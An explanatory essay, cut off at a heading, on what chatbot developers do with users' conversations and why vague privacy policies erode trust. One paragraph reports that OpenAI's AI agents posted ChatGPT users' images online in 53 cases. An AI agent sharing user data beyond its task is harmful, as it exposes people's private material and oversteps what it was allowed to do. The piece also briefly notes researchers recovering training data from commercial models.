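# Unclear data policies and public trust in AI developers

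## What AI developers collect from conversations and what users cannot check

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots use large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. These models run on the developer's computers, so everything a person types, says or uploads goes to a company (OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini). Within the law and its own promises, the company can choose to store the conversation, let staff read it, or train later models on it. Developers set out their promises in privacy policies, terms of service and help pages, and outsiders have little other information about what happens to their conversations.

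King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rules for a single chatbot were spread across several documents, at least six in OpenAI's case, and essential information was often missing. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most, but not all, let users opt out of having their future conversations used for training. King and colleagues add that chats can reveal far more about a person than a search query does, because the back-and-forth draws out context and people attach documents, photographs and recordings. ChatGPT alone had 700 million users in August 2025, and OpenAI (September 2026), in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

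### One conversation, step by step

Suppose someone photographs a letter from a hospital, uploads it to a consumer chatbot and asks what the diagnosis means.

The developer receives the question, the photograph and much that the user did not type. According to the October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the company collects prompts, files, shared screens, the user's general location, device identifiers and information from connected apps. The letter also names other people, such as the consultant, who have not agreed to this collection.

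Before answering, a model may write a reasoning trace, which is text where it works towards a reply. Users often see only a summary of the trace, or nothing. Google includes "model thinking steps" among the data it collects. On its help page about consumer data, OpenAI gives prompts, responses and "other content such as images and files" as examples of what it may use to improve its models, but does not specify whether hidden traces are included.

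Users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At OpenAI, either rating can release the whole conversation for training, even if the user has opted out. Software also checks conversations for signs of abuse. A question about a diagnosis will normally pass, but one about a drug's lethal dose may be flagged. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that, for consumer accounts, the company may use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team, which works on enforcing its usage rules, whether or not the user has allowed training. The same rule applies to harmless questions that are flagged.

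OpenAI stores chats on its own systems and on those of service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. If a user deletes a chat, OpenAI later erases it unless it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it. De-identifying a chat removes names and account links, but the remaining content may still point to a person. Copies last from hours to years, depending on the kind.

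AI developers let people read some conversations. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to open a chat to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Opting out removes only the last of these reasons. Google sends some Gemini chats to reviewers, who judge whether the answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful and write a better one for the model to learn from. Anthropic bars its employees from reading consumer chats by default, with exceptions for feedback and for enforcing its rules.

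Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers receive them. This removes the account name, but a hospital letter in the chat would still include the patient's name unless another filter catches it. Anthropic describes such a filter in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, where it promises to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises more vaguely to take steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets. Neither document gives a figure for how much gets through.

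User content that ends up in a training set can leak even if no model memorizes it. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had posted ChatGPT users' images online in 53 cases. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), the users had agreed to let their content be used for training, and the images had passed through a filter meant to break the link to their owners. The agents shared the images through links that OpenAI described as not publicly accessible, and most of the material has since been removed. OpenAI did not say whether the images showed real people.

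### How a conversation improves a model

A model consists of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them a little at a time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned", for which the model must supply the next word. Early guesses are almost random. After millions of sentences they are good. Most of this happens in pretraining, the long first stage on bulk text. If a text consists of the word-pieces x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the model trains to reduce

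L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. Reducing L for a given text means making those very words more probable.

A developer can train a model to predict the text of users' conversations, and of all the uses of a conversation, this one carries the greatest risk that private words will resurface. If a user pastes in a hospital letter, the model practises reproducing it. One letter among billions of documents will usually leave little trace, but text that occurs many times leaves more, which is why OpenAI removes duplicates. OpenAI also states that its models keep no copies of what they train on. This accurately describes how the models work but offers little reassurance, because researchers have recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models by undoing the training that makes them behave well.

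A developer can also keep the user's question and discard the rest. In a technique called distillation, it gives the question to a large, expensive model and trains a small, cheap one to imitate the answer. The small model receives the user's words as input and isn't trained to predict them. This lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a helpful answer about the letter will probably repeat the diagnosis.

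Developers use many rated replies to train a reward model, which reads a conversation and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like the reply. They then train the main model to earn high numbers. A single number can carry very little of the original wording. Experiments on code-completion models support this. The models were significantly less likely to reproduce examples used only to train the reward model, or only in the stage after it, than examples used to train them directly. However, text that a model had already memorised in direct training mostly stayed memorised, and one method that learns directly from people's preferences, without a reward model, made repetition more likely.

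Users can give feedback without clicking a rating button, for example by replying "no, that is the wrong drug." Researchers have trained models on real conversations by showing the model the user's follow-up, recording how its answer changes, and teaching it to give the changed answer without seeing the follow-up.

Finally, a conversation can become a training exercise. A programmer's session with a coding assistant may begin with a broken program and end with a working one, which together make a task with a checkable result. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts such a task repeatedly and earns a reward each time it succeeds. The reward carries almost no text, so the model is unlikely to repeat the programmer's sentences, but it might learn the programmer's method and use it for everybody. That hardly matters to someone who shared a medical letter, but it may be the whole concern for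 a company or a researcher. It is also not settled that the risk of repetition is low. Other experiments found that models readily reproduce data from reinforcement learning, and that comparing texts by spelling instead of meaning missed at least nine tenths of what could be extracted.

Developers' consumer terms rarely separate these uses. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Willison (2026) asked what it means for a company to use his data "to improve model performance". For example, he asked whether a stranger could get a secret access key out of the model after it had slipped by accident into a coding session. Someone at OpenAI assured him that the company takes great pains to prevent this, but would not describe how.

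### Why businesses get the opposite default

How developers use conversations depends heavily on the kind of account. Anthropic has two help pages titled *Is my data used for model training?*, one listing the circumstances in which it will train on consumer chats and the other promising not to train on commercial customers' chats by default. OpenAI likewise leaves business and API data out of training unless an organisation chooses to share it. (An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model.) Google's rules for API customers depend on whether they pay. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, in a copy from April 2025, allow the company to use whatever people submit through the free service to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it.

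| Developer | Consumer account | Business or API account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on content unless the user opts out | Does not train unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | May train on chats and coding sessions if the user's setting allows it | Does not train by default; may train on feedback or on data the customer chooses to share |
| Google | May train on chats while the Keep activity setting is on | Free API use may improve products; work and school accounts may have different terms |

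Anthropic's consumer wording, under which the user chooses to allow training, sounds like an opt-in. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe it as an opt-out since September 2025 and write that Anthropic previously trained only on material that users had explicitly reported. Both descriptions can be accurate if the setting allows training by default. Mireshghallah and Li also report that Google's setting is on by default for adults.

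The legal reason for treating business and consumer accounts differently is who counts as responsible for the data. When a company buys Claude for its staff, Anthropic treats the company as the "controller", which instructs Anthropic on how it may use the data, and itself as a "processor" acting on the company's behalf. A processor that trained its own models on a client's files without being told to would exceed its role. With a consumer account, the developer itself decides what the data is used for and needs a legal ground for that use. In Europe, OpenAI and Google rely on "legitimate interests", which does not require the person's consent.

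Bargaining power probably matters as much. A bank can refuse to sign and has confidentiality duties to its own customers, while an individual has to accept the standard terms or go without the service. Mireshghallah and Li argue that people who cannot afford better plans end up giving up their data in exchange for access, but this is too strong for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, where free users can turn training off. They also observe that a paid ChatGPT Plus subscription has the same default as a free account. The difference between individual and business customers is mainly in who has to act to keep their data out of training. Opting out can also remove features. A Gemini user who switches off Keep activity loses some connected apps, including Google Workspace. An employee who pastes a client's contract into a personal account gets the consumer default, whatever the employer has negotiated.

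### Stored, looked at, trained on

Arguments about a particular conversation often confuse whether the company stored it, whether a person or program looked at it, and whether a model trained on it. One can happen without another. When Gemini's Keep activity setting is off, Google still stores chats for a short time but does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. An OpenAI investigator may read a chat from a user who has opted out of training, and the chat may still not be used for training. Software can select a conversation for training without anyone reading it. Deleting the stored copy afterwards does not undo the training, because the model's parameters keep any adjustment the text caused.

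A developer can truthfully say that nobody looked at a user's data without answering whether the data was used for training. In its September 2026 dispute with two mathematicians, OpenAI said that it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem at issue, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models.

Users cannot check any of this directly. Their chat history shows only what the developer displays, and a chat that no longer appears there may survive in a de-identified copy or in a service provider's files. The best available tool is a legal request for one's own data, a right that Anthropic acknowledges and California's privacy law provides. But Google says that when users delete their activity, it does not delete chats its service providers have reviewed, because those chats are no longer connected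 to an account. A request for a copy of those chats is likely to fail for the same reason.

OpenAI monitors and logs every access to user content, but it keeps the log, so users cannot check who has viewed their conversations. It is even harder to check whether a conversation was used for training. A person could plant an invented phrase in a conversation and ask a later model to complete it. A correct completion would be strong evidence of training. A failed one would prove very little, since distillation, reward models and reinforcement learning can all use a conversation without teaching the model the phrase. Users can see their own choice in the settings menu, but not the systems that select training data.

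This is why misuse is so much easier to suspect than to prove. Misuse here means using a person's data in a way that breaks the law or the developer's stated terms. If a user left the default setting unchanged, training on their hospital letter is not misuse, provided the law allows it, even if the user would object. Training on the letter after the user opted out is misuse unless an exception applies. The images that OpenAI's agents posted come close to misuse. The users had agreed to training, but OpenAI also says that it shares the minimum necessary content with trusted service providers, and an agent's stray upload is hard to reconcile with that promise.

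The US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies that misused personal information to train AI systems delete both the data and the resulting algorithms. As of 2025, King and colleagues knew of no such action against a large chatbot developer. Vague terms also limit what can count as misuse. OpenAI's consumer phrase "improve model performance" covers every kind of training described above, so a user who left the setting on and learned that a conversation had become a reinforcement learning task could not point to a broken promise.

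## Why people read an unclear policy as a bad sign

A user who reads that a developer may use conversations "to improve model performance" has to guess what that covers and cannot check the guess. Some users assume the worst. In the early 1980s, economists showed that this conclusion is sensible only under strict conditions. Later experiments found that people often do not reason as the economists' models predict. Many trust silence more than they should, and a clear notice that protects customers can drive them away.

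### Why silence can count as evidence

Grossman's *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) model sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. Sellers can keep quiet but cannot lie, because buyers can verify anything a seller discloses, such as an audited account. Milgrom showed that buyers will then expect any information a seller withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

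Suppose products score from 1 to 10 and each seller can prove the score for free. Buyers start by assuming that a product with an undisclosed score is average, a 5.5, so every seller with a 6 or more does better by disclosing it. Buyers then know that the undisclosed scores run from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so the sellers with a 4 or a 5 disclose theirs too. That leaves scores from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, which gives the seller with a 3 a reason to disclose. The seller with a 2 follows. Only the seller of the worst product discloses nothing, and buyers correctly assume that its score is 1.

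An AI developer that never trains on the chats of people who have opted out has good reason to say so, like a seller whose product has a high score. It could easily do this in one sentence, without exceptions. If it instead writes that it may use content to improve its services, a reader can reasonably ask why it didn't make the clearer statement.

Reading an unclear policy as a bad sign makes sense only if the developer knows the answer users want, can prove it and would lose little by giving it, and if users know all this too. Privacy policies meet these conditions poorly, especially the need for proof. Users see a promise without evidence, and a developer that ignores opt-outs could make the same promise as one that honours them, though it would be taking a risk. Bhatia and Breaux (2018) point out in *Semantic Incompleteness in Privacy Policy Goals* that US regulators may compare a company's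 policy with its practice after a breach or misuse, so a clear false promise is riskier to write than a vague one.

Honest companies also have reasons to write loosely. Bhatia and Breaux note that one policy often has to cover many products, and that companies want room for practices they have not started yet. Zhou et al. (2026) similarly note that a vague policy stays valid as technology changes, but they add that some companies use vague terms as a "dark pattern", a design that works against the user, to gain more control over personal information. Readers cannot tell from the policy alone which motive a company had.

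A developer may not know the answer itself, which weakens the inference further. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller tests a product and the test occasionally gives no clear result. A seller who learns that the quality is high announces it, while one who learns that it is low keeps quiet. The buyer cannot distinguish this silence from that of a seller whose test was inconclusive, and so overrates the bad product. Similarly, OpenAI's reply to the two mathematicians, that it could not rule out some use of their de-identified data, may accurately describe what its records show. But a company that knew the answer and preferred not to give it could use the same words, and an outsider could not tell the difference.

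### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that one developer in ten breaks its promises about user data, and that 95% of these developers write vague policies because clear terms would make them easier to catch. Suppose also that half of the honest developers write vague policies, for the innocent reasons above.

Out of 1,000 developers, 100 break their promises and 95 of those have vague policies. Of the 900 honest developers, 450 have vague policies. Someone reading a vague policy is therefore dealing with one of 545 developers, 95 of which break their promises. In the notation of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence,

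P(breaks promises | vague) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.095 / 0.545 ≈ 17%.

Before reading a policy, the reader should put the chance that a developer breaks its promises at 10%. A vague policy raises that to 17%. A clear policy that outsiders can check lowers it to about 1%, since only 5 of the 455 developers with clear policies break their promises. Vagueness is therefore weak evidence of misuse. In this example, 83% of the developers with vague policies are honest, so a user who treats vague wording as proof of misuse will usually be wrong.

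The result depends heavily on how many honest developers write vaguely. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only that share.

| Honest developers that write vaguely | Suspicion after a vague policy | Suspicion after a clear policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

When 95% of honest developers are vague too, a vague policy doesn't help the reader judge whether a developer is honest, and suspicion stays at its initial 10%. This happens when vague wording becomes an industry norm. A defender of one company can fairly say that its policy is no worse than anyone else's and that its wording is no reason to single it out. But this argument removes only the extra suspicion. The reader still has the original doubt and can no longer use the policy to reduce it.

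When unclear policies are the norm, suspicion of promise-breakers falls from 17% to 10%, while suspicion of honest developers that would have written clearly rises from 1% to 10%. Average suspicion across all 1,000 developers is 10% in every row, because wording does not change how many break their promises. Clear terms only shift suspicion from the honest developers that use them onto the rest.

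In the bottom row, an honest developer cannot earn more trust by writing a clear policy, because promise-breakers write clear policies just as often as honest developers do, 5% of the time. But if clear terms came with a check that would expose a false promise, and only one promise-breaker in 200 dared to write them, a reader of a clear policy should put the chance that its developer is a promise-breaker at about 1%. This holds even if 95% of honest developers are still vague. Suspicion of the vague developers would rise only from 10% to 10.4%. So a developer that breaks with the norm can gain a lot of trust without making its competitors look much worse, and they will feel little pressure to follow it.

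### Readers who trust silence too much

The argument so far describes what a careful reader should conclude. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested what people actually do in a simple game. A sender held private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, much as the theory predicts. However, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been shown.

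Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they thought receivers would act, and their expectations were right on average. They withheld bad news because they expected some receivers to be lenient. In a market like this, unraveling stops partway, and a company with something to hide can do well by saying little.

Receivers made this mistake when they lacked repeated feedback, as chatbot users usually do. A buyer who keeps choosing unlabelled goods soon discovers what they are like, but a chatbot user almost never learns whether a conversation went into a training set, and so cannot find out whether a vague term was hiding something. Based on such findings, a column on VoxEU, a site where economists discuss policy, recommended that policymakers help customers to "understand the sound of silence".

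People may also read an unclear policy too favorably. Martin, a scholar of business ethics, argued in *Privacy Notices as Tabula Rasa* (2014) that consumers project their expectations onto privacy notices, reading in protections that the text does not contain. Bhatia and Breaux explain how two users might interpret the statement "we may share your location information" differently. One assumes that the company shares it to provide the service the user asked for, and underestimates the risk. Another assumes an unstated second purpose and may overestimate the risk.

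A vague policy can worry some people whose data is safe while reassuring others whose data is not. Counting complaints would reveal only the first group.

### What vague words do to perceived risk

When researchers make the wording vaguer and keep the rest of a situation the same, people become more wary. *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues, 2016) builds a classification of vague terms from 15 privacy policies. Vague terms in privacy policies include modal words such as "may", "might" and "possibly", and loose quantities such as "some", "most" and "including but not limited to".

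They then showed people pairs of terms and asked for comparisons. To turn these judgements into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

If one term scores three times as high as another, people should judge it vaguer about three times in four. The ranking covers combinations as well as single words, because a sentence can be vague about both the action ("may share") and the information ("some personal information").

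Bhatia and colleagues measured how vague wording affects readers using factorial vignettes, short scenarios in which researchers vary several details independently to separate the effect of each. As vagueness increased, people became less accepting of the privacy risk and less willing to share personal information. Because the scenarios involved no misuse, this is the most direct evidence that wording alone can create suspicion. People may react less strongly to a policy they have merely clicked past, since the study showed participants the wording and real users have to look for it.

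Bhatia and Breaux studied missing information rather than vague words. When a policy mentions an action such as sharing, a reader might ask what the company shares, with whom, why and under what conditions. The researchers marked up 202 statements from the policies of five American retailers, including Costco and Lowe's, and found 281 actions involving data and 17 kinds of detail that might accompany them. In their vignettes, people perceived less risk when a statement included the purpose of the action and the condition under which it happens.

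The retailers supplied these details unevenly. For the 85 actions that involved using data, the researchers counted 69 purposes but only 10 conditions. For the 87 that involved passing data to others, they counted 49 conditions but only 10 purposes. The retailers therefore most often left out the purpose of the practice that made participants least willing to share information. Only one of the 19 actions that involved keeping data came with a duration.

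For a chatbot, this would favour "we train on your chats to improve our models, if you have left the training setting on" over "we may use content to improve our services". The first version admits more, and it also names a purpose and a condition. Plain wording does not always help, however, because what a company says may itself be alarming. In 2015 Snapchat's terms said broadly but clearly that it could review or delete content "at any time and for any reason", and some users reported deleting their accounts.

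People also worry about what a company will do after they commit. In a survey experiment on buying a mobile app, doubts about privacy made people less willing to buy, even after researchers accounted for doubts about the seller and the product. The belief that the company could act without being noticed once it had the data contributed strongly to these privacy doubts. Chatbot users are more exposed to this problem because they share new material with every message, and the developer can find new uses for it years later.

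Experiments with AI products are rarer. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a factorial vignette experiment in which participants rated scenarios about sharing chatbot data that varied in seven details. The researchers used linear mixed models to account for some participants being stricter than others across the scenarios they rated. Ratings depended significantly only on whether the user had given informed consent and whether someone had anonymised the data or removed identifying details. It made no significant difference whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company, whether it was used for research or advertising, what kind of content it was, or where it went.

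This partly conflicts with the retail findings, in which stating a purpose lowered perceived risk. People may want to be told some purpose but care less which one it is, or a purpose may matter little once the scenario also describes consent and anonymisation. Either way, the result suggests that vagueness in a chatbot policy should do the most harm in the wording of the opt-out and the explanation of "de-identified", and developers tend to be vague about both. Participants also did not give the hospital more leeway than the technology company, so a developer may not be able to rely on its good name.

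### How people judge someone who will not answer

According to the disclosure argument, people are suspicious of silence because they infer that the hidden fact is bad. But *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016), by Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton of Harvard Business School, describes seven experiments that point to a different reason. People disliked those who withheld information even when they did not think the hidden fact was especially bad.

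In *Clinton's critical mistake in handling her email release*, a report for PBS NewsHour, Akpan (2016) describes two experiments on how people judge someone who withholds information. In one, 126 people chose between two possible dates. One admitted to not normally telling partners about a sexually transmitted disease, and the other declined to answer the question. The person who declined could at worst be as bad as the one who admitted it, but 64% preferred the one who admitted it. In the other experiment, 178 people acted as employers and compared two applicants. One admitted to having received an F, and the other would not disclose their lowest grade. No grade is lower than an F, yet 89% chose the applicant who admitted to one.

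The job experiment also shows that people marked the silent applicant down for refusing to answer, since they did not think that applicant had done worse. John told the Harvard Gazette in *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016) that participants guessed the silent applicant's worst grade was significantly higher than the other applicant's, but still found the silent applicant less trustworthy. Akpan describes the guesses slightly differently, reporting that participants thought both applicants had probably failed.

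To test whether people would act on this, the researchers had participants play a trust game. One player received $5 and could pass any of it to a second player. The experimenters tripled whatever the first player passed on, and the second player could return some or none of it. First players passed on less when they knew their partner had declined to answer questions, so they got less back.

People judged applicants less favorably for declining to answer a question, even when the hidden fact was flattering, such as having donated blood. This is hard to explain if people are only guessing that the hidden fact is bad. If they judge companies the way they judge applicants, users will think less of an AI developer for being evasive about its data practices, whatever they suspect it of doing and even if those practices are good.

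People often don't expect to lose trust by withholding information. When 103 participants imagined that they had smoked marijuana and faced a question about drugs on a job application, 70% chose not to answer, although a similar group of employers preferred an applicant who said yes. John suspects that this is because people who confess to something see the other person's shock, while people who refuse to answer don't see the trust they lose. Lawyers who draft a policy are in much the same position, since they hear about a sentence that exposes the company to a claim but rarely about the reader who gave up on it. The experiments didn't test this comparison, as they involved individuals and not legal departments.

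The effect appeared when people chose to withhold information, so a developer that explains that it cannot answer because of, say, a court order would probably lose less trust. The effect also depends on people expecting an answer. John contrasts an applicant who leaves a question about drugs blank with one who was never asked, whose silence the interviewer will not notice. Most people never ask a chatbot developer about their data. Once they do, perhaps because a news story worried them or they have just uploaded a hospital letter, a sentence about what the developer "may" do with their data looks like a refusal to answer.

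Dana Carney, a business psychologist at the University of California who was not involved in the experiments, offered Akpan a simpler explanation, which is that people resent the effort of working out why somebody has declined to answer. This would also apply to privacy terms spread over half a dozen documents, even if nothing in them were evasive.

### When a clear notice lowers trust

Formal privacy notices, like vague policies, can make people suspicious. *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (Brough, Norton and colleagues, 2022) reports an analysis of public companies' privacy notices, a survey of managers, a field study and five online experiments. Most managers expected a notice to make customers feel more secure, but formal notices often reduced trust and interest in buying, even when they emphasised objective protection or left out any mention of worrying practices. The title compares a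 privacy notice to bulletproof glass in a house, which makes a visitor wonder about the neighbourhood.

The field study matters most here because it involved customers making real decisions. Norton explains in Ohio State's *Online privacy notices* that prominently displaying detailed privacy protections at a financial services firm significantly reduced enrolment. This rules out the objection that people only claim to dislike notices when a researcher asks them.

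Brough and colleagues also found that the harm from privacy notices disappeared when customers already had a reason to be distrustful. In *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, an interview with the researchers, Beck and Sanwal (2023) go further and describe notices as helpful in that situation. In the last experiment, both the presence of privacy information and its conspicuous absence reduced people's intention to buy, so hiding the terms doesn't solve the problem either, at least once customers notice that they are missing.

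These findings fit the disclosure argument if the effect of a notice depends on whether the reader was already worried. A page of safeguards makes someone signing up casually think of a danger they had not considered. Someone who looks for the page already has that danger in mind and wants an answer. Chatbot developers serve both kinds of reader, and the same person is often both at different times. A company that judged its notices only by how many people finished signing up would learn to make them short and easy to miss, and would be unprepared when a user needed one.

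The researchers found that a short statement of concern, such as "We care about protecting your privacy!", weakened the effect. In one experiment, a 22-word notice that included a six-word statement of this kind produced more interest in buying than no notice. Norton's explanation is that customers need to believe a company both wants to protect their data and can, and that wanting to seems to matter more for privacy.

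A developer that breaks its promises can write those six words as easily as an honest one, so they are a poor reason to trust a developer. In the worked example, a phrase that every developer uses would leave suspicion at exactly 10%, so by the economists' standard it contains no information. Such phrases still reassure people, though. In a field experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that offered all 4,494 undergraduates some Bitcoin, irrelevant but reassuring information about privacy made students less likely to avoid surveillance, whatever they had said about valuing privacy.

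Measured trust is therefore a poor test of a privacy policy, because friendly wording can raise it and accurate wording can lower it. People judging a developer from outside can learn more by asking whether the company would face consequences if a statement were false. A false claim that "We delete a deleted chat from our systems within 30 days" could lead to a lawsuit, while a false claim that "We care about your privacy" would have no consequences.

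### Distrust alongside growing use

Beck and Sanwal cite a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which about 79% of Americans were concerned about how companies used their data. Pew asked about companies in general, three years before ChatGPT was released. The survey shows that many people were already uneasy about corporate data use when chatbots arrived, but it does not measure how many distrust any particular developer, or whether their concern is about training, staff access or security breaches.

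Meanwhile, use has grown rapidly, and ChatGPT alone gained about half a billion users between August 2025 and September 2026. This combination of worry and use is older than AI. In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) describe how opponents of stricter regulation call it a paradox, because people express deep concern in survey after survey but few act on it when they face a real choice. The usual explanation is that people do not care very much, but there are at least three others, which would call for different responses.

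Convenience is one reason people use chatbots despite privacy concerns. A chatbot is useful today, whereas the harm from a leaked conversation is uncertain and probably far off. In the MIT experiment, a little extra navigation had a tangible effect on how well students protected their privacy, often in sharp contrast to their stated preferences. If a few extra clicks can change what people do, then most users leaving a training setting alone is little evidence of whether they approve of training.

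Some people may also not opt out because they are resigned, believing that companies will use their data whatever they choose. Only about 0.23% of online advertisements shown to Americans go to people who have opted out of behavioural targeting, but that figure fits resignation, inconvenience and indifference equally well. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to ask people who did not opt out whether they thought opting out would work. If they said no, better evidence that the setting works would matter more than an easier menu.

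A lack of real alternatives is the explanation most closely tied to the industry norm for why worried users stay with a developer. All six developers that King and colleagues examined appeared to train on chats by default, so a worried user would gain little by switching among them. Staying is therefore a reasonable choice and not a sign of trust. Bhatia and Breaux cite a study by Tsai and colleagues in which shoppers considered privacy information when choosing a website and were willing to pay to protect their privacy. People can act on their concern when they can see a difference between sellers.

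People may also not have one stable level of concern that surveys could measure. In an experiment on Facebook data, people valued their own data 22% less under an opt-out default and 37% less when a lower price was mentioned first. A default that allows training may therefore lead people to value their data less. If so, developers cannot treat the small number of opt-outs as independent evidence that users are content.

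Growing use of chatbots is weak evidence of trust. It would be stronger evidence if users chose a product with vague terms over a comparable one with clear, checkable terms. This doesn't mean users are secretly unhappy. Many probably accept the exchange of their data for the service, and it is a good one for someone asking for a recipe.

### Past scandals and present wording

Even if people read an unclear policy as a bad sign, a sceptic could argue that wording is a side issue because people distrust technology companies for what they have done. The best-known case began with a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it, ostensibly for academic research, and through it the firm Cambridge Analytica harvested data on more than 50 million people, which it used to help target advertising in Donald Trump's presidential campaign. People who remember this can be suspicious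 of a company without reading a vague policy, and clearer wording may not reassure them.

The reputation explanation has some merit, but in the vignettes of Bhatia and colleagues, people were less willing to share information when the wording was vaguer, without any scandal to explain the difference. Wording therefore has an effect of its own, though vignettes cannot show how large it is compared with that of a famous scandal. Reputation alone also doesn't easily explain the results of the chatbot vignettes. If people were reacting mainly to the record of technology companies, they should have objected more when the data went to one of them than when it went to a hospital, but they did not do so to any significant degree. A scenario that named a company fresh from a scandal might have produced a different result.

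The two explanations also fit together. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a developer breaks its promises, after someone reads its policy, equal the odds before reading multiplied by how many times more common the policy's wording is among promise-breakers than among honest developers. In the worked example, 95% of promise-breakers and 50% of honest developers use vague terms, so reading vague terms multiplies the odds by 1.9. A scandal changes the odds before reading, and the wording then multiplies those odds.

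Suppose a scandal has raised a reader's initial suspicion from 10% to 30%. A vague policy then raises it to 45%, an increase of 15 points, compared with 7 points before the scandal. A clear and checkable policy instead lowers it from 30% to about 4%. On these figures, wording matters most for a developer that people already distrust, which is the opposite of the sceptic's practical lesson. A prominent notice is also less of a risk for such a developer, because Brough and colleagues found that notices did not put off customers who already had a reason for distrust.

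## Writing the training terms and the opt-out

Clear terms help a developer only if readers understand what it does with their chats. Two close studies of chatbot policies suggest that even specialists struggle to work this out.

King and colleagues worked from 28 documents. For each of six developers, they took the main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They then opened a new account and collected whatever the sign-up pages, chat window and settings led to. They classified the provisions by hand, using categories mostly from California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work.

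The paper still contradicts itself in places. Its text counts all six companies as training on chats by default, but its summary table marks Amazon "Not Specified". Amazon's written policies didn't state a default, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. The text finds no clear way to opt out at Google, while the table records one. A footnote describes Anthropic's 2025 change of default as a move from opt-out to opt-in, but the body correctly describes the reverse. Users skimming a help page are probably even more likely to misunderstand the terms than this careful research team.

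Christakis (2026), a law professor in Grenoble, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* Between 1 and 23 February 2026, he read their policies, terms, help pages and announcements, and captured settings screens and warnings. Where the documents were ambiguous, he reported the ambiguity rather than guessing. All five companies allowed themselves some use of chats for improvement unless the user opted out, but the ways to opt out and their side effects differed.

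| Chatbot | How a user opts out | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A switch in Data Controls, or a request through the privacy portal | Nothing; chat history stays |
| Gemini | Turn off Keep Activity | Google stops saving chats beyond short-term storage, so users cannot easily return to them |
| Claude | A switch in the privacy settings | Anthropic keeps the data for a shorter time |
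| Grok | Separate controls on X and on grok.com | Grok still works |
| DeepSeek | The policy mentions a right to opt out but gives no clear path | Not stated |

Both studies relied on what the companies publish, so neither could test whether the opt-outs work. Policies also change quickly, and several changed while King and colleagues were reading them.

The suggested wordings below assume that a developer's practice matches what these documents describe. Whoever drafts the terms has to check each sentence with the engineers who run the training systems. If the engineers cannot confirm a sentence, the company needs to find out what its systems do before it publishes a claim about them.

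### The default and the products it covers

In September 2026, OpenAI stated on its help page that it "may use your content to train our models" unless the user opts out, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). "May" can mean that OpenAI has permission and routinely trains on chats, that it uses only a few, or that it is keeping the option open. King and colleagues treated such wording as an admission that a company trains on chats, unless the company explicitly denied it. A user could just as easily conclude that their own chats probably won't be used.

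"Opt in" and "opt out" cause trouble of their own, as the conflicting descriptions of Claude's setting show. It is safer to state the position of the switch:

> When you open a personal account, the training setting is on. While it is on, we choose some of your chats and train our models on them. You can turn it off at any time in Settings, under Data Controls.

The terms should also state which products the opt-out covers. OpenAI's page describes services for individuals "such as" ChatGPT, so readers have to work out what else is included. Grok is harder to work out because people who use it inside the social network X opt out in X's settings, while the separate Grok website has its own controls. Since January 2026, X's general terms have also given the company a licence to use people's prompts and Grok's answers "for any purpose". Christakis thinks this appears to undercut the opt-out.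 Another reading is that the licence gives X broad rights and the setting is a promise not to use all of them. X could settle this by adding a sentence to its terms that says whether the opt-out limits the licence.

Large companies with many products have a wider version of the same problem. King and colleagues could not establish whether writing in Google Docs, for example, produces training data for Gemini. A drafter should list the products, and say which document wins if two disagree:

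> This setting covers every chat you have while signed in to a personal account, on our website and in our apps, on free and paid plans. It does not cover the products on this list, which have their own settings. Work accounts are covered by your employer's contract. If our general terms give us wider rights, this setting overrides them.

### What "improve" means, and what happens to old chats

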